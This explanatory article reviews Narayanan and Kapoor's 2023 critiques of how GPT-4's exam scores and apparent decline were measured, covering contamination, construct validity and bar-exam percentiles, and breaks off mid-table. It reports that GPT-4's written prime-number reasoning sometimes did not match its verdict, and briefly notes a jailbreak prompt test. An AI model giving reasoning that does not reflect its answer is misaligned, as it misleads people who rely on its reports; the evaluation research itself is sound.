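# Arvind Narayanan's 2023 critiques of how GPT-4's capabilities were measured and reported

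## What did OpenAI report about GPT-4, and who objected?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, launched it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its scores on many exams meant for people, including the American bar exam, the SAT, the GRE, high-school Advanced Placement (AP) tests and the theory papers for sommeliers. GPT-4 did well on most of them. Later that month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published an essay disputing what the scores meant. In July they challenged the claim that GPT-4 was getting worse, and in October they gave a talk on why language models are hard to test.

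Narayanan wrote all three critiques with Kapoor. Narayanan taught computer science at Princeton and became director of its Center for Information Technology Policy in July 2023, after the first essay (Rouse, 2023, *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy*). Kapoor was a doctoral student at the same center. That September, *Time* magazine put both on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Gilpin (2023), in *PU Professor and His Graduate Student Join List of Most Influential People*, mentions a book in progress, *AI Snake Oil*, which came out a year later. Kapoor has since finished his doctorate and is about to join the University of California, Berkeley.

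Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter had the same title as the book. In *At a glance*, an index of their essays, they describe the project of those years as "calling out dubious and harmful AI applications". In September 2025 they renamed the newsletter AI as Normal Technology to mark a shift of interest towards the medium-term future, so the 2023 posts now appear under the new title.

### How a language model is made and tested

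A developer makes a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, while an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the right prediction more likely next time. This is by far the longer stage, and it takes months for the largest models. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result "just a fancy autocomplete" in their July piece, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). It continues text but does not hold a conversation. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which developers repeat regularly, then trains it to answer users. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge sample answers and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

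OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the exams' multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning to find out which stage of training accounted for its results. The average score barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, though individual exams varied more (AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%). OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pre-training. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a similar distinction. They use "capability" to mean what a model can do under some suitable prompt (the text a user gives it), and "behaviour" to mean what it does in response to a given prompt.

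Pre-training also gives a model a training cutoff, the date after which little or no text entered the training data. The first GPT-4's cutoff was September 2021, though OpenAI notes that the data included a small amount of later material. The cutoff is useful to testers because a model is unlikely to have memorised questions first published after that date.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score a model. MMLU, a standard benchmark in 2023, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, answered 70.0%. OpenAI also used the human exams as benchmarks.

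Such a score loses much of its meaning if the training data contains the test questions, a problem called contamination. *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs* (Reiter, 2024) applies the term to cases where a model has already been exposed to the test data. Exposure to close variants of a question can have a similar effect. The model may then answer by memorization, recalling all or part of the training text instead of working out the answer.

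Construct validity, a separate issue, is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A written driving test, for example, is a fair measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road but a poor measure of whether they can park. When a person gets a good grade, examiners can usually assume that it reflects the person's knowledge and skills. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, argues that when a language model gets the same grade, it is unclear what the test has measured.

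### What OpenAI published and what it withheld

OpenAI disclosed far more about GPT-4's results than about the model itself. It said that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the usual neural-network design for language models, and that it was trained on public data, such as internet text, and data licensed from other parties. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, the contents of the dataset and the details of the training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected the safety case for secrecy to become obvious within a few years.

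OpenAI's secrecy drew immediate criticism. Mollman (2023) collected some of the reactions in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI complained that a 98-page paper disclosed nothing about the training set, and Walid Magdy of the Alan Turing Institute proposed the name "ClosedAI". OpenAI did release its software for building and running benchmarks, and it promised further technical details to some outside parties who could advise it on transparency. But anyone who wanted to check the exam scores needed to search the training set for exam questions, and nobody outside the company could do that.

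OpenAI's results table has 34 rows. The selection below includes some of the weaker scores; the figures in brackets are percentiles among human test takers.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 (about 90th) | 213 / 400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 (about 88th) | 149 (about 40th) |
| GRE Verbal | 169 / 170 (about 99th) | 154 / 170 (about 63rd) |
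| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 (about 54th) | 4 / 6 (about 54th) |
| AP Biology | 5 / 5 (85th–100th) | 4 / 5 (62nd–85th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 (8th–22nd) | 2 / 5 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 / 150 (6th–12th) | 36 / 150 (10th–19th) |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

About nine in ten test takers score at or below the 90th percentile. AP exams have only five grades, so many candidates share each one and the percentile is given as a range. GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam but did no better on GRE Writing or the two AP English exams. It solved 31 of 41 easy programming puzzles from the website Leetcode and 3 of 45 hard ones. OpenAI cited the bar result in its abstract alongside the phrase "human-level performance", and acknowledged in the same sentence that GPT-4 was less capable than people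 in many real-world situations.

### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI took its questions from the most recent publicly available official past exams, or from practice exams in study guides it bought for 2022 and 2023. In the multiple-choice sections, the prompt began with solved questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation and the correct letter. GPT-4 then wrote its own explanation and chose a letter. OpenAI's published example, for AP Art History, has five solved questions before the one GPT-4 had to answer.

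Most of these sections came in pairs. OpenAI's staff adjusted their method on one exam in each pair, then ran the other once for the reported score, a sensible guard against tuning the method to the test. A biology olympiad and a set of medical questions had no second exam, so staff used the settings that had worked on AP Biology. GPT-4 answered each written question once. For formal essays, the prompt included a high-scoring sample GRE essay because the model's replies might otherwise have been unnaturally terse. One or two paid contractors experienced in grading such essays marked the results. OpenAI marked the other written answers itself, following the official guidelines.

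Turning marks into exam scores took some approximation. The GRE was easy, since its formula is public:

score = 130 + 40 × (share of questions answered correctly)

A 163 on the quantitative section therefore means 82.5% correct. For the SAT and the AP exams, OpenAI used conversion charts and calculators from test-preparation websites. It then looked up each score in the latest available distribution of human results to get a percentile. But Martínez points out in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* that the bar exam's administrators publish no official percentiles and that OpenAI cited no source for its figure. OpenAI also searched the pre-training data for fragments of the exam questions and reported that contamination had very little effect on the scores.

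OpenAI used different versions of GPT-4 for different parts of the testing. It used a version dated 1 March 2023 for the multiple-choice questions, an unfinished version from 23 February for the written questions, and a version made in December 2022 for the biology olympiad.

Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and gives participants an Elo rating, as in chess, that rises and falls with their results. To calculate GPT-4's rating of 392, OpenAI tested the model on ten recent contests of about six problems each, allowing ten attempts per problem, and worked out where its rating would settle if it kept repeating the same performance. OpenAI simulated every contest 100 times and averaged the ratings. The model solved nothing in roughly half of the simulations, which produces a rating of zero and pulls down the average. Its highest rating on a single contest was around 1300.

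Outside collaborators from CodeX, a legal technology center at Stanford, and the company Casetext tested GPT-4 on the bar exam. Casetext had a commercial interest in the outcome because it had just launched CoCounsel, a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. The exam has a multiple-choice part worth 200 points, six essay questions worth 120 in total, and two longer practical exercises, worth 80 in total, in which candidates draft legal documents from a supplied file. For the written parts, the team used the questions from July 2022, ten months after GPT-4's training cutoff. For the multiple-choice part, it used a full-length practice exam, publicly available for purchase, that the official examiners had assembled from earlier years' questions. Unlike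 OpenAI, the team gave the model no solved examples, but it did split the written questions into their sub-questions and submit these one at a time.

Two members of the team, a law professor and a practising attorney, graded the written answers together, using real candidates' sample answers as a guide. They gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts. That is 70% of the marks, or 84 points for the essays and 56 for the exercises. Adding 157 for multiple choice gives 297, one point less than in OpenAI's table. Katz and colleagues admit that they could not reproduce the official grading, and they posted the model's answers for others to judge. GPT-4 would still have passed under somewhat harsher grading. The strictest state that uses the exam requires 273 points, so with the same multiple-choice score, GPT-4 would have failed there only if its written average fell below about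 3.5.

### The objections

The day after the launch, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's own university, Illinois Tech, presented the result as proof that an AI program could do complex legal tasks as well as people or better. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to this kind of inference. That same month, in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, they argued that OpenAI may have tested GPT-4 on its training data and that, even if it had not, exams designed for people reveal very little about how a model would handle a professional's real work.

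Other researchers shared their concerns. The essay credits the linguist Emily Bender with the point about construct validity. When Heaven surveyed the field in August, he found that a growing number of researchers wanted to overhaul how they tested language models. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told him that testing a machine in this way "doesn't mean the same thing that it means for a human". Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind similarly objected that psychological tests rest on assumptions that may not hold for a language model.

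A second dispute began in July, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a handful of tasks and reported large differences, some for the worse. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had declined and took the paper as confirmation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied by 19 July, arguing that the paper documents a change in GPT-4's behaviour but contains no evidence of a loss of capability. The other reading persisted, as in DW's *Is ChatGPT getting dumber?* (2023), published on 28 July.

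Narayanan and Kapoor's talk, *Evaluating LLMs is a minefield* (LLM stands for large language model), followed on 4 October at the launch of Princeton Language and Intelligence, a university initiative to strengthen academic expertise in language models. They based it on their earlier newsletter posts, including those from March and July. They argued that existing ways of evaluating chatbots and language models work badly, above all for questions about their effects on society, and that there is no quick fix.

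## Did GPT-4's exam scores show what they seemed to show?

Narayanan and Kapoor first addressed contamination in their March essay for AI Snake Oil. Most of their evidence came from programming problems, which have known publication dates.

### Programming problems before and after the cutoff

Soon after GPT-4's launch, the machine-learning engineer Horace He tested it on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Luck is a poor explanation, since ten successes distributed at random among twenty problems would all fall on the older ten only about once in 185,000 tries. But the recent problems might have been harder than the older ones, even though they were also labeled easy.

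Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on easy Codeforces problems from different points in 2021. It regularly solved those published before 5 September but none published after 12 September. Problems are unlikely to become much harder within a week, and GPT-4's training cutoff was that same month. When given the title of a Codeforces problem, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have memorized the link in training. This shows that it remembered where the problem appeared, but not that it remembered the solution. The sudden drop in September is better evidence that recall helped GPT-4 solve problems.

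That October, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) made the same comparison on a much larger scale in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*. They tested GPT-4 on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it, and recorded the share of each problem's test cases that its code passed. They also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, because the more often people have copied a problem there, the more likely it is that the training data contained it.

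The team then estimated how the odds of passing a test case rose with the GitHub count, controlling for Codeforces's difficulty ratings. Without that control, easy problems could have produced the pattern if people shared them more often and GPT-4 also solved them more often. For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the GitHub count multiplied the odds by 1.045, which would turn a 50% chance into about 51%. For later problems the multiplier was 1.000, meaning no relationship, and its 95% confidence interval (0.986 to 1.014) excludes the earlier value.

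The contrast was greater on Project Euler, a site of maths puzzles that usually have a single number as the answer. The team asked GPT-4 for the number without code. The multiplier before the cutoff was 1.478, and GPT-4 solved none of the 72 later puzzles (the paper's text gives 73). A single number is easy to memorise and often very hard to calculate without running a program, so recall should matter more on Project Euler than on Codeforces.

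Roberts and colleagues could not rule out a hidden factor that affected both a problem's exposure and GPT-4's success on it. One of their direct tests for memorization also found no relation between GPT-4's ability to reproduce a problem's title and the problem's GitHub count. Memorization did not fully explain GPT-4's programming performance either, since GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 at every level of difficulty, on both earlier and later Codeforces problems.

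This doesn't undermine the Codeforces rating that OpenAI published. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that OpenAI had used recent contests, and GPT-4 did very badly on them. They suspected contamination in the other exams because GPT-4 had evidently memorised public problems and they knew of no clean way to sort exam questions by date.

But some of those questions do have dates. OpenAI took its written AP questions from the 2022 exams, months after the cutoff. GPT-4 earned 85% of the marks on the six Biology questions and 95% on the five in US History, but only 50% in Calculus and 45% in Microeconomics. So it could do well on new questions in some subjects.

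In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for the bar exam because OpenAI had credited outside collaborators with running it, which they took to imply a fresh exam. The written questions were newer than the training cutoff, but the multiple-choice questions, worth half the marks, came from a practice exam that the official examiners had released in 2021. Candidates had to buy that exam, so the training data is less likely to have included a copy. Katz and colleagues also relied on OpenAI's own search of the training data, which found none of the bar questions.

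### How OpenAI searched for exam questions

OpenAI removed everything except letters and digits from the exam questions and the pre-training text. It then picked three random 50-character strings from each question, or used the whole question if it was shorter. If any of these appeared in a training document, OpenAI flagged the question as contaminated. It recalculated the exam score without the flagged questions and published the lower of the two scores.

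The method is good at finding exact copies, but it can miss a question whose details have changed. Take a law question about the sale of a horse, in which a name or a price appears at least once in every 40 letters and digits. Suppose the training data contains the same question from a study guide, except that Alice has become Diana, Ben has become Tom and $500 has become $800. Every 50-character string in the exam question includes at least one of the changed names or prices, so none of these strings occurs in the study guide's version. OpenAI would pass the question as clean whichever three strings it picked, even if the study guide had also given the model the answer.

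The check would rarely miss a copy with only one changed digit. It would miss one only if all three random strings included that digit, and at most 50 of the 151 possible strings do, so the chance is under 4%.

Narayanan and Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy". They recommended comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, because two versions of the same question should have similar embeddings even when the wording differs. They conceded that there is no objective cutoff for how similar is too similar, and thought the right threshold depended on the purpose of the test. Any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work, so having any bar exam questions in the training data could inflate an estimate of how useful the model would be to a lawyer.

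OpenAI admitted that small differences in wording could hide a match. It also warned of false alarms, because it had compared only the questions and ignored the answers. Its main defence was that GPT-4 did not do consistently better on the questions it had flagged. These are some of the multiple-choice results:

| Exam | Questions | Flagged | Correct among flagged | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
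| LSAT | 100 | 39% | 64.1% | 83.6% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 35% | 71.4% | 88.5% |
| MKSAP (medical knowledge) | 1,080 | 19% | 73.0% | 75.1% |
| AP World History | 55 | 27% | 100% | 92.5% |
| AP English Literature | 55 | 82% | 75.6% | 60.0% |

Across all the exams, the differences went in both directions about equally often, so OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect. MKSAP is the best evidence for this because it is by far the largest set. With 200 flagged questions, chance alone could shift the gap by about seven percentage points either way, so the result makes a large benefit from contamination unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The AP English Literature figures point the other way, but only ten of that exam's questions were unflagged.

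The LSAT result is less reassuring than it looks, because it exposes a weakness in the comparison. Seeing a question in training should not make a model 20 points worse at answering it, so the flagged questions were probably harder or of a different kind. A difference like that could also hide a benefit from memorization. OpenAI did not control for difficulty, although Roberts and colleagues later did.

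GPT-4 also may not have seen many of the flagged questions. OpenAI flagged all three of the written AP English Literature questions and four of the five in US History, although these came from exams held after the training cutoff. They were most likely flagged because such questions quote older poems, novels and historical documents, or repeat standard instructions from year to year. If so, the flagged group contained many questions that were new to the model, while the "clean" group may have contained reworded versions of old ones. Comparing the two groups would then understate any effect of contamination. OpenAI's figures therefore make it unlikely that exact copies raised the scores much, but they do not resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about close variants.

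In one clear case, OpenAI's search found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, had accidentally entered the training data, and OpenAI dropped that benchmark from its results. BIG-bench's creators had tried to prevent this by putting a marker in every file so that developers could find and exclude it.

### What an exam for people measures in a model

Narayanan and Kapoor considered contamination a smaller problem than construct validity. A language model's training data is so large that it almost always includes something close to the question, so the model may need much shallower reasoning than a person would. It could then fail on a task with few precedents, such as working out the consequences of a new court decision. They added that professional exams, especially the bar exam, already overemphasize subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at.

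In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, similarly argues that a closed-book exam is in effect open-book for a model with so much text distilled into it. He also notes that the bar exam tests general principles instead of any actual state's law.

The bar exam tests more than knowledge. For its two practical exercises, candidates receive all the law they need and a warning that familiar-looking cases may differ from the real ones. Katz and colleagues expected these exercises to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays because it had to set aside what it had learned about real law, but they gave it the same average mark on the exercises and the essays. In one exercise, GPT-4 correctly identified which of two invented states' laws governed the annulment of a marriage, while ChatGPT chose the wrong one. These results count against the claim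 that GPT-4 passed on knowledge alone, although the exercises came with an organized file and a defined task, which a client's problem often lacks.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, partly addresses the worry about contamination. The researchers, four from Microsoft and one from OpenAI, tested GPT-4 on official practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise. They bought the questions from the examiners, who keep them behind a paywall. With five solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 answered about 87% of the questions correctly on each of two sets, compared with 54% and 59% for GPT-3.5. The pass mark is around 60%.

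Nori and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 reproduce the questions, to test whether it had memorised them. It never reached a 50% match on the medical questions. On SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension benchmark, it reproduced questions almost perfectly 17% of the time. They caution that although a match is strong evidence of memorisation, the lack of one proves little. Even so, the lack of matches and the paywall together make contamination an unlikely explanation for a score so far above the pass mark.

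Their results are less reassuring about validity. About one question in seven referred to a photograph, chart or other image, and the team used a version of GPT-4 that could not see images. With the five examples in the prompt, it still got 70% of these questions right in one set and 80% in the other. One question described a patient with ten years of heartburn and referred to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the correct cause from the written history alone. A student might sensibly do the same, but a correct answer is no evidence that the model can interpret the photograph. Nori and colleagues acknowledge a "large gap" between exam results and successful use in a clinic, and they did not score GPT-4 on the licensing exam's interactive patient simulations. In an update to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor welcomed this admission and the use of paywalled questions, but noted that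 the study included no real-world evaluation.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a model that relies on memorization should be very sensitive to wording. They cited Melanie Mitchell, who had changed details of a business-school exam question in a way that would not fool a person but did fool ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. A reader of AI Snake Oil tried the same prompt several times on GPT-4 and reported a correct answer every time. That result weakens the example as evidence about GPT-4, but it covers only one question, and Narayanan and Kapoor had called for a more elaborate experiment.

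Martínez tested another kind of prompt sensitivity on the bar exam's multiple-choice section by changing the instructions instead of the questions. GPT-4 answered 70.9% correctly when he only asked it to answer, and 79.5% when he told it that it was taking the bar exam, specified the format and supplied solved examples. He estimated that this raised it from the 64th percentile of first-time candidates to the 87th. A person's knowledge of law does not depend on the instructions, so a single percentile describes the model together with its prompt.

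### The bar exam percentile

OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam depends on which test-takers it is compared with. The most prominent unofficial charts for converting scores to percentiles came from Illinois. The chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300, about what GPT-4 got, at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and repeat candidates score much lower. In February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it. The July chart puts GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile.

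July also has its repeat candidates, so Martínez estimated the scores of first-time candidates separately. He assumed that they followed a bell curve, took the average from national figures and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. Finally, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers or were about to. His estimated percentiles are as follows:

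| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract gives about the 48th percentile for the whole exam among those who passed, but its own numbers support the 45th. By Martínez's estimate, 31% of first-time candidates score below 270 and 62% score below GPT-4. The share of successful candidates whom it beat is therefore:

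(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

Even these figures depend on the written marks being accurate. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result almost exactly, with GPT-4 answering 75.6% of questions correctly compared with 75.7% originally. He was less confident about the essays, because the graders had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and did not initially mark the answers blind. The sample answers they used as a guide had no scores. Martínez does not dispute that GPT-4 passed, but if the written mark were nine points too high out of 200, its written work would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th.

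Two of the original researchers, Katz and Bommarito, rejected the correction when it appeared in May 2023. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called the 90th percentile conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set students back. The percentile had appeared only in a footnote to their March draft, and they said they planned to correct public misunderstandings in the final version. Neither reason addresses the large number of repeat candidates in February. The 90th percentile is a fair reading of the February chart, but it is a misleading answer to what most people were asking, which was how GPT-4 compared with lawyers.

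### Contamination since GPT-4

Newer models have done very well on problems they cannot have memorised. At the 2025 ICPC, the leading programming contest for university teams, OpenAI's system solved all 12 new problems, one more than the best human team (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). Two and a half years earlier, GPT-4 had failed every recent problem in Horace He's test, though they were among the easiest on Codeforces.

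Contamination has remained a problem for benchmarks whose questions are public and stay the same for years. Roberts and colleagues had predicted that such benchmarks would go stale faster and faster as developers trained new models on more recent text, and they urged researchers to release questions in stages. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from public GitHub projects, became a standard test of programming ability after GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

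## Did GPT-4 get worse between March and June 2023?

OpenAI released new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in June 2023. It kept the March versions available to developers as snapshots, dated versions that it leaves unchanged for a time, so Chen, Zaharia and Zou could give both versions of each model the same prompts. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, from July, covers four tasks. These are the results for three of them:

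| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (500 numbers) | Correct | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Programming (50 easy Leetcode problems) | Accepted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

On the fourth task, a set of visual puzzles, both models improved by about two percentage points. The models were not supposed to answer the sensitive questions, so GPT-4's lower answer rate on them is arguably an improvement too. GPT-4 also became harder to trick. When the researchers put the same questions inside a popular prompt for getting round safety rules, it answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June.

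Most of the attention went to the prime-number questions. The researchers asked about 500 different numbers, and the paper used 17077 as an example. But Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*, told *Fortune* readers that they had asked about 17077 repeatedly. Digital Trends quoted a post from 19 July announcing that GPT-4 "is getting worse over time, not better". The paper encouraged this reading by describing performance on some tasks as "substantially worse", but Zou was more careful in interviews. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, he called it "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was improving or declining.

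Some users also suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 on purpose to cut computing costs. OpenAI denied this, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors were not suggesting it.

### Capability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor base their reply in AI as Normal Technology on the premise that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which costs too much to repeat. Updates only fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress an ability, so the model's behaviour may change a lot, but its capabilities should stay much the same.

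GPT-4's average exam score barely changed with fine-tuning, which supports the premise. But OpenAI's comparison left out written questions, because OpenAI thought a fine-tuned model's skill at following instructions would give it an unfair advantage on them. The comparison also predates the June update.

If a capability is whatever a model can do under some suitable prompt, no number of failed prompts can prove that the model has lost it, which makes the argument hard to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the paper contained no evidence of lost capability, but that doesn't show that GPT-4 kept all its capabilities.

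The premise is less certain for newer models, which developers also train to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model anything new. They often compare how many problems a model solves in one attempt with how many it solves at least once in 256 attempts. The second figure is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by capability, although a few successes may be lucky guesses.

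In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that models without reinforcement learning catch up with models that have had it when both get enough attempts, which suggests that the training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this. The researchers tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate in one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and raised the success rate to 18.4%, which is 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

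So the untrained model could write most of the text, but it could not make the important choices itself. When Zhang and colleagues kept the trained model's opening word but used the untrained model's first choice wherever else the two models disagreed, the success rate reached only 14.7%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning may struggle to add abilities. In the method they studied, each attempt earns credit according to this formula:

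credit = (reward − average reward for the group of attempts) / spread of rewards in the group

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If every attempt at a problem fails, the numerator is zero for all of them. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, which it most needs to learn from.

To get round this, the team found problems near or beyond the limit of what each model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a stronger teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. They repeated this three times. On average, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions may account for much of that gain, so it does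 not show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Cai and colleagues also cite researchers who found that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities without this method.

Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that post-training does not change a model's capabilities was reasonable for GPT-4 in 2023, but it is no longer a safe assumption for current models.

### The programming result

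GPT-4's apparent decline at programming came from formatting. The prompt asked for "the code only", but in June both models began to put marks before and after the program. These marks make a chat window display the program as code, but they are not part of the programming language. The researchers sent the answers unedited to Leetcode's automatic judge, which rejected those with the marks.

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the June version's attempt to be helpful had counted against it. They also wrote that the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct, which is not quite right. The judge did run each problem's tests, but it rejected correct and incorrect programs alike because of the marks.

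In a later revision, Chen and colleagues removed the marks and submitted the programs again:

| Version | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing the marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

The June version solved nine more problems than the March version. With only 50 problems, some of that improvement may be luck, but there is no sign of a decline in programming ability. The June version did fail to follow the instruction, though, and that would have broken any product that ran its code automatically.

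### The prime numbers

A whole number above 1 is prime if its only divisors are 1 and itself, and composite otherwise. To check whether 17077 is prime, it is enough to divide it by each prime up to its square root, about 131. The researchers used chain-of-thought prompting, meaning they asked the model to write out its reasoning steps before answering.

But all 500 test numbers were prime. A model that always answered "prime" without doing any arithmetic would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction, and they called all four versions "equally awful".

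Chen and colleagues then added composites to their own test, in equal numbers. The last two rows of this table show what a fixed answer would score:

| Version | Primes correct | Composites correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The June result confirms the criticism. GPT-4 answered "composite" to 98.7% of the questions, so its overall score was about the same as random guessing would produce. The March result fits the criticism less well, because GPT-4 recognised 70% of the composites, which a model that almost always guessed "prime" could not have done.

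The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 meet that condition. About 67% are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit. A model that recognised only those as composite and called every other number prime would get about 67% of typical composites right, close to the March version's 70%, but it would get all of Narayanan and Kapoor's wrong. Neither team published this calculation, which assumes that Chen and colleagues' composites were typical of the range and does not prove that GPT-4 worked this way.

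It is fair to call the models "equally awful" on hard composites, but the March version was clearly more useful than the June one on a more ordinary mix of numbers.

Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that the default answer had flipped because OpenAI happened to include fewer primes and more composites in its later fine-tuning. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this. For GPT-3.5, part of the change came from the order in which it answered and reasoned. In March it tended to write "No" first and then correctly conclude that the number was prime, which still counted as a wrong answer. In June it reasoned first.

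### Was GPT-4 really checking for divisors?

The two sides also disagreed about the March version's written reasoning. When asked whether 19997 is prime, it correctly listed the primes it needed to try, from 3 to 139, and wrote that none of them divided the number, but it showed no divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that it was only pretending to check. They said a list of remainders would have been clear evidence of reasoning, and acknowledged a grey area between the two cases.

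Chen and colleagues considered the logic mostly sound and published a second GPT-4 response to the same question, with all 33 divisions written out. The whole-number part of every result is correct, although five of the decimals are off by more than 0.2. It would be hard to produce that list without doing some arithmetic.

A prime number is a poor test of whether GPT-4 really checked for divisors, however, because "not divisible" is the right answer every time. A composite number in the paper's appendix is a better test. Asked about 4323, GPT-4 wrote that dividing by 3 gives "1441 with a remainder" and that dividing by 11 gives 393 with a remainder, and it wrongly concluded that 4323 was prime. Both divisions are exact. In this example at least, GPT-4 did the arithmetic but its verdict did not depend on the result, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion more than the 19997 transcript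 does.

### What the reply does not explain away

Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to the paper's first version. The final revision, from October 2023, adds more tests, and some of the declines it reports are harder to dismiss.

The most striking case involves happy numbers. A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits. For example, 19 leads to 82, then 68, then 100, then 1. The researchers asked the models to count the happy numbers in a short range, usually six to ten numbers long.

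| GPT-4 version | Without a request for steps | With a request for steps |
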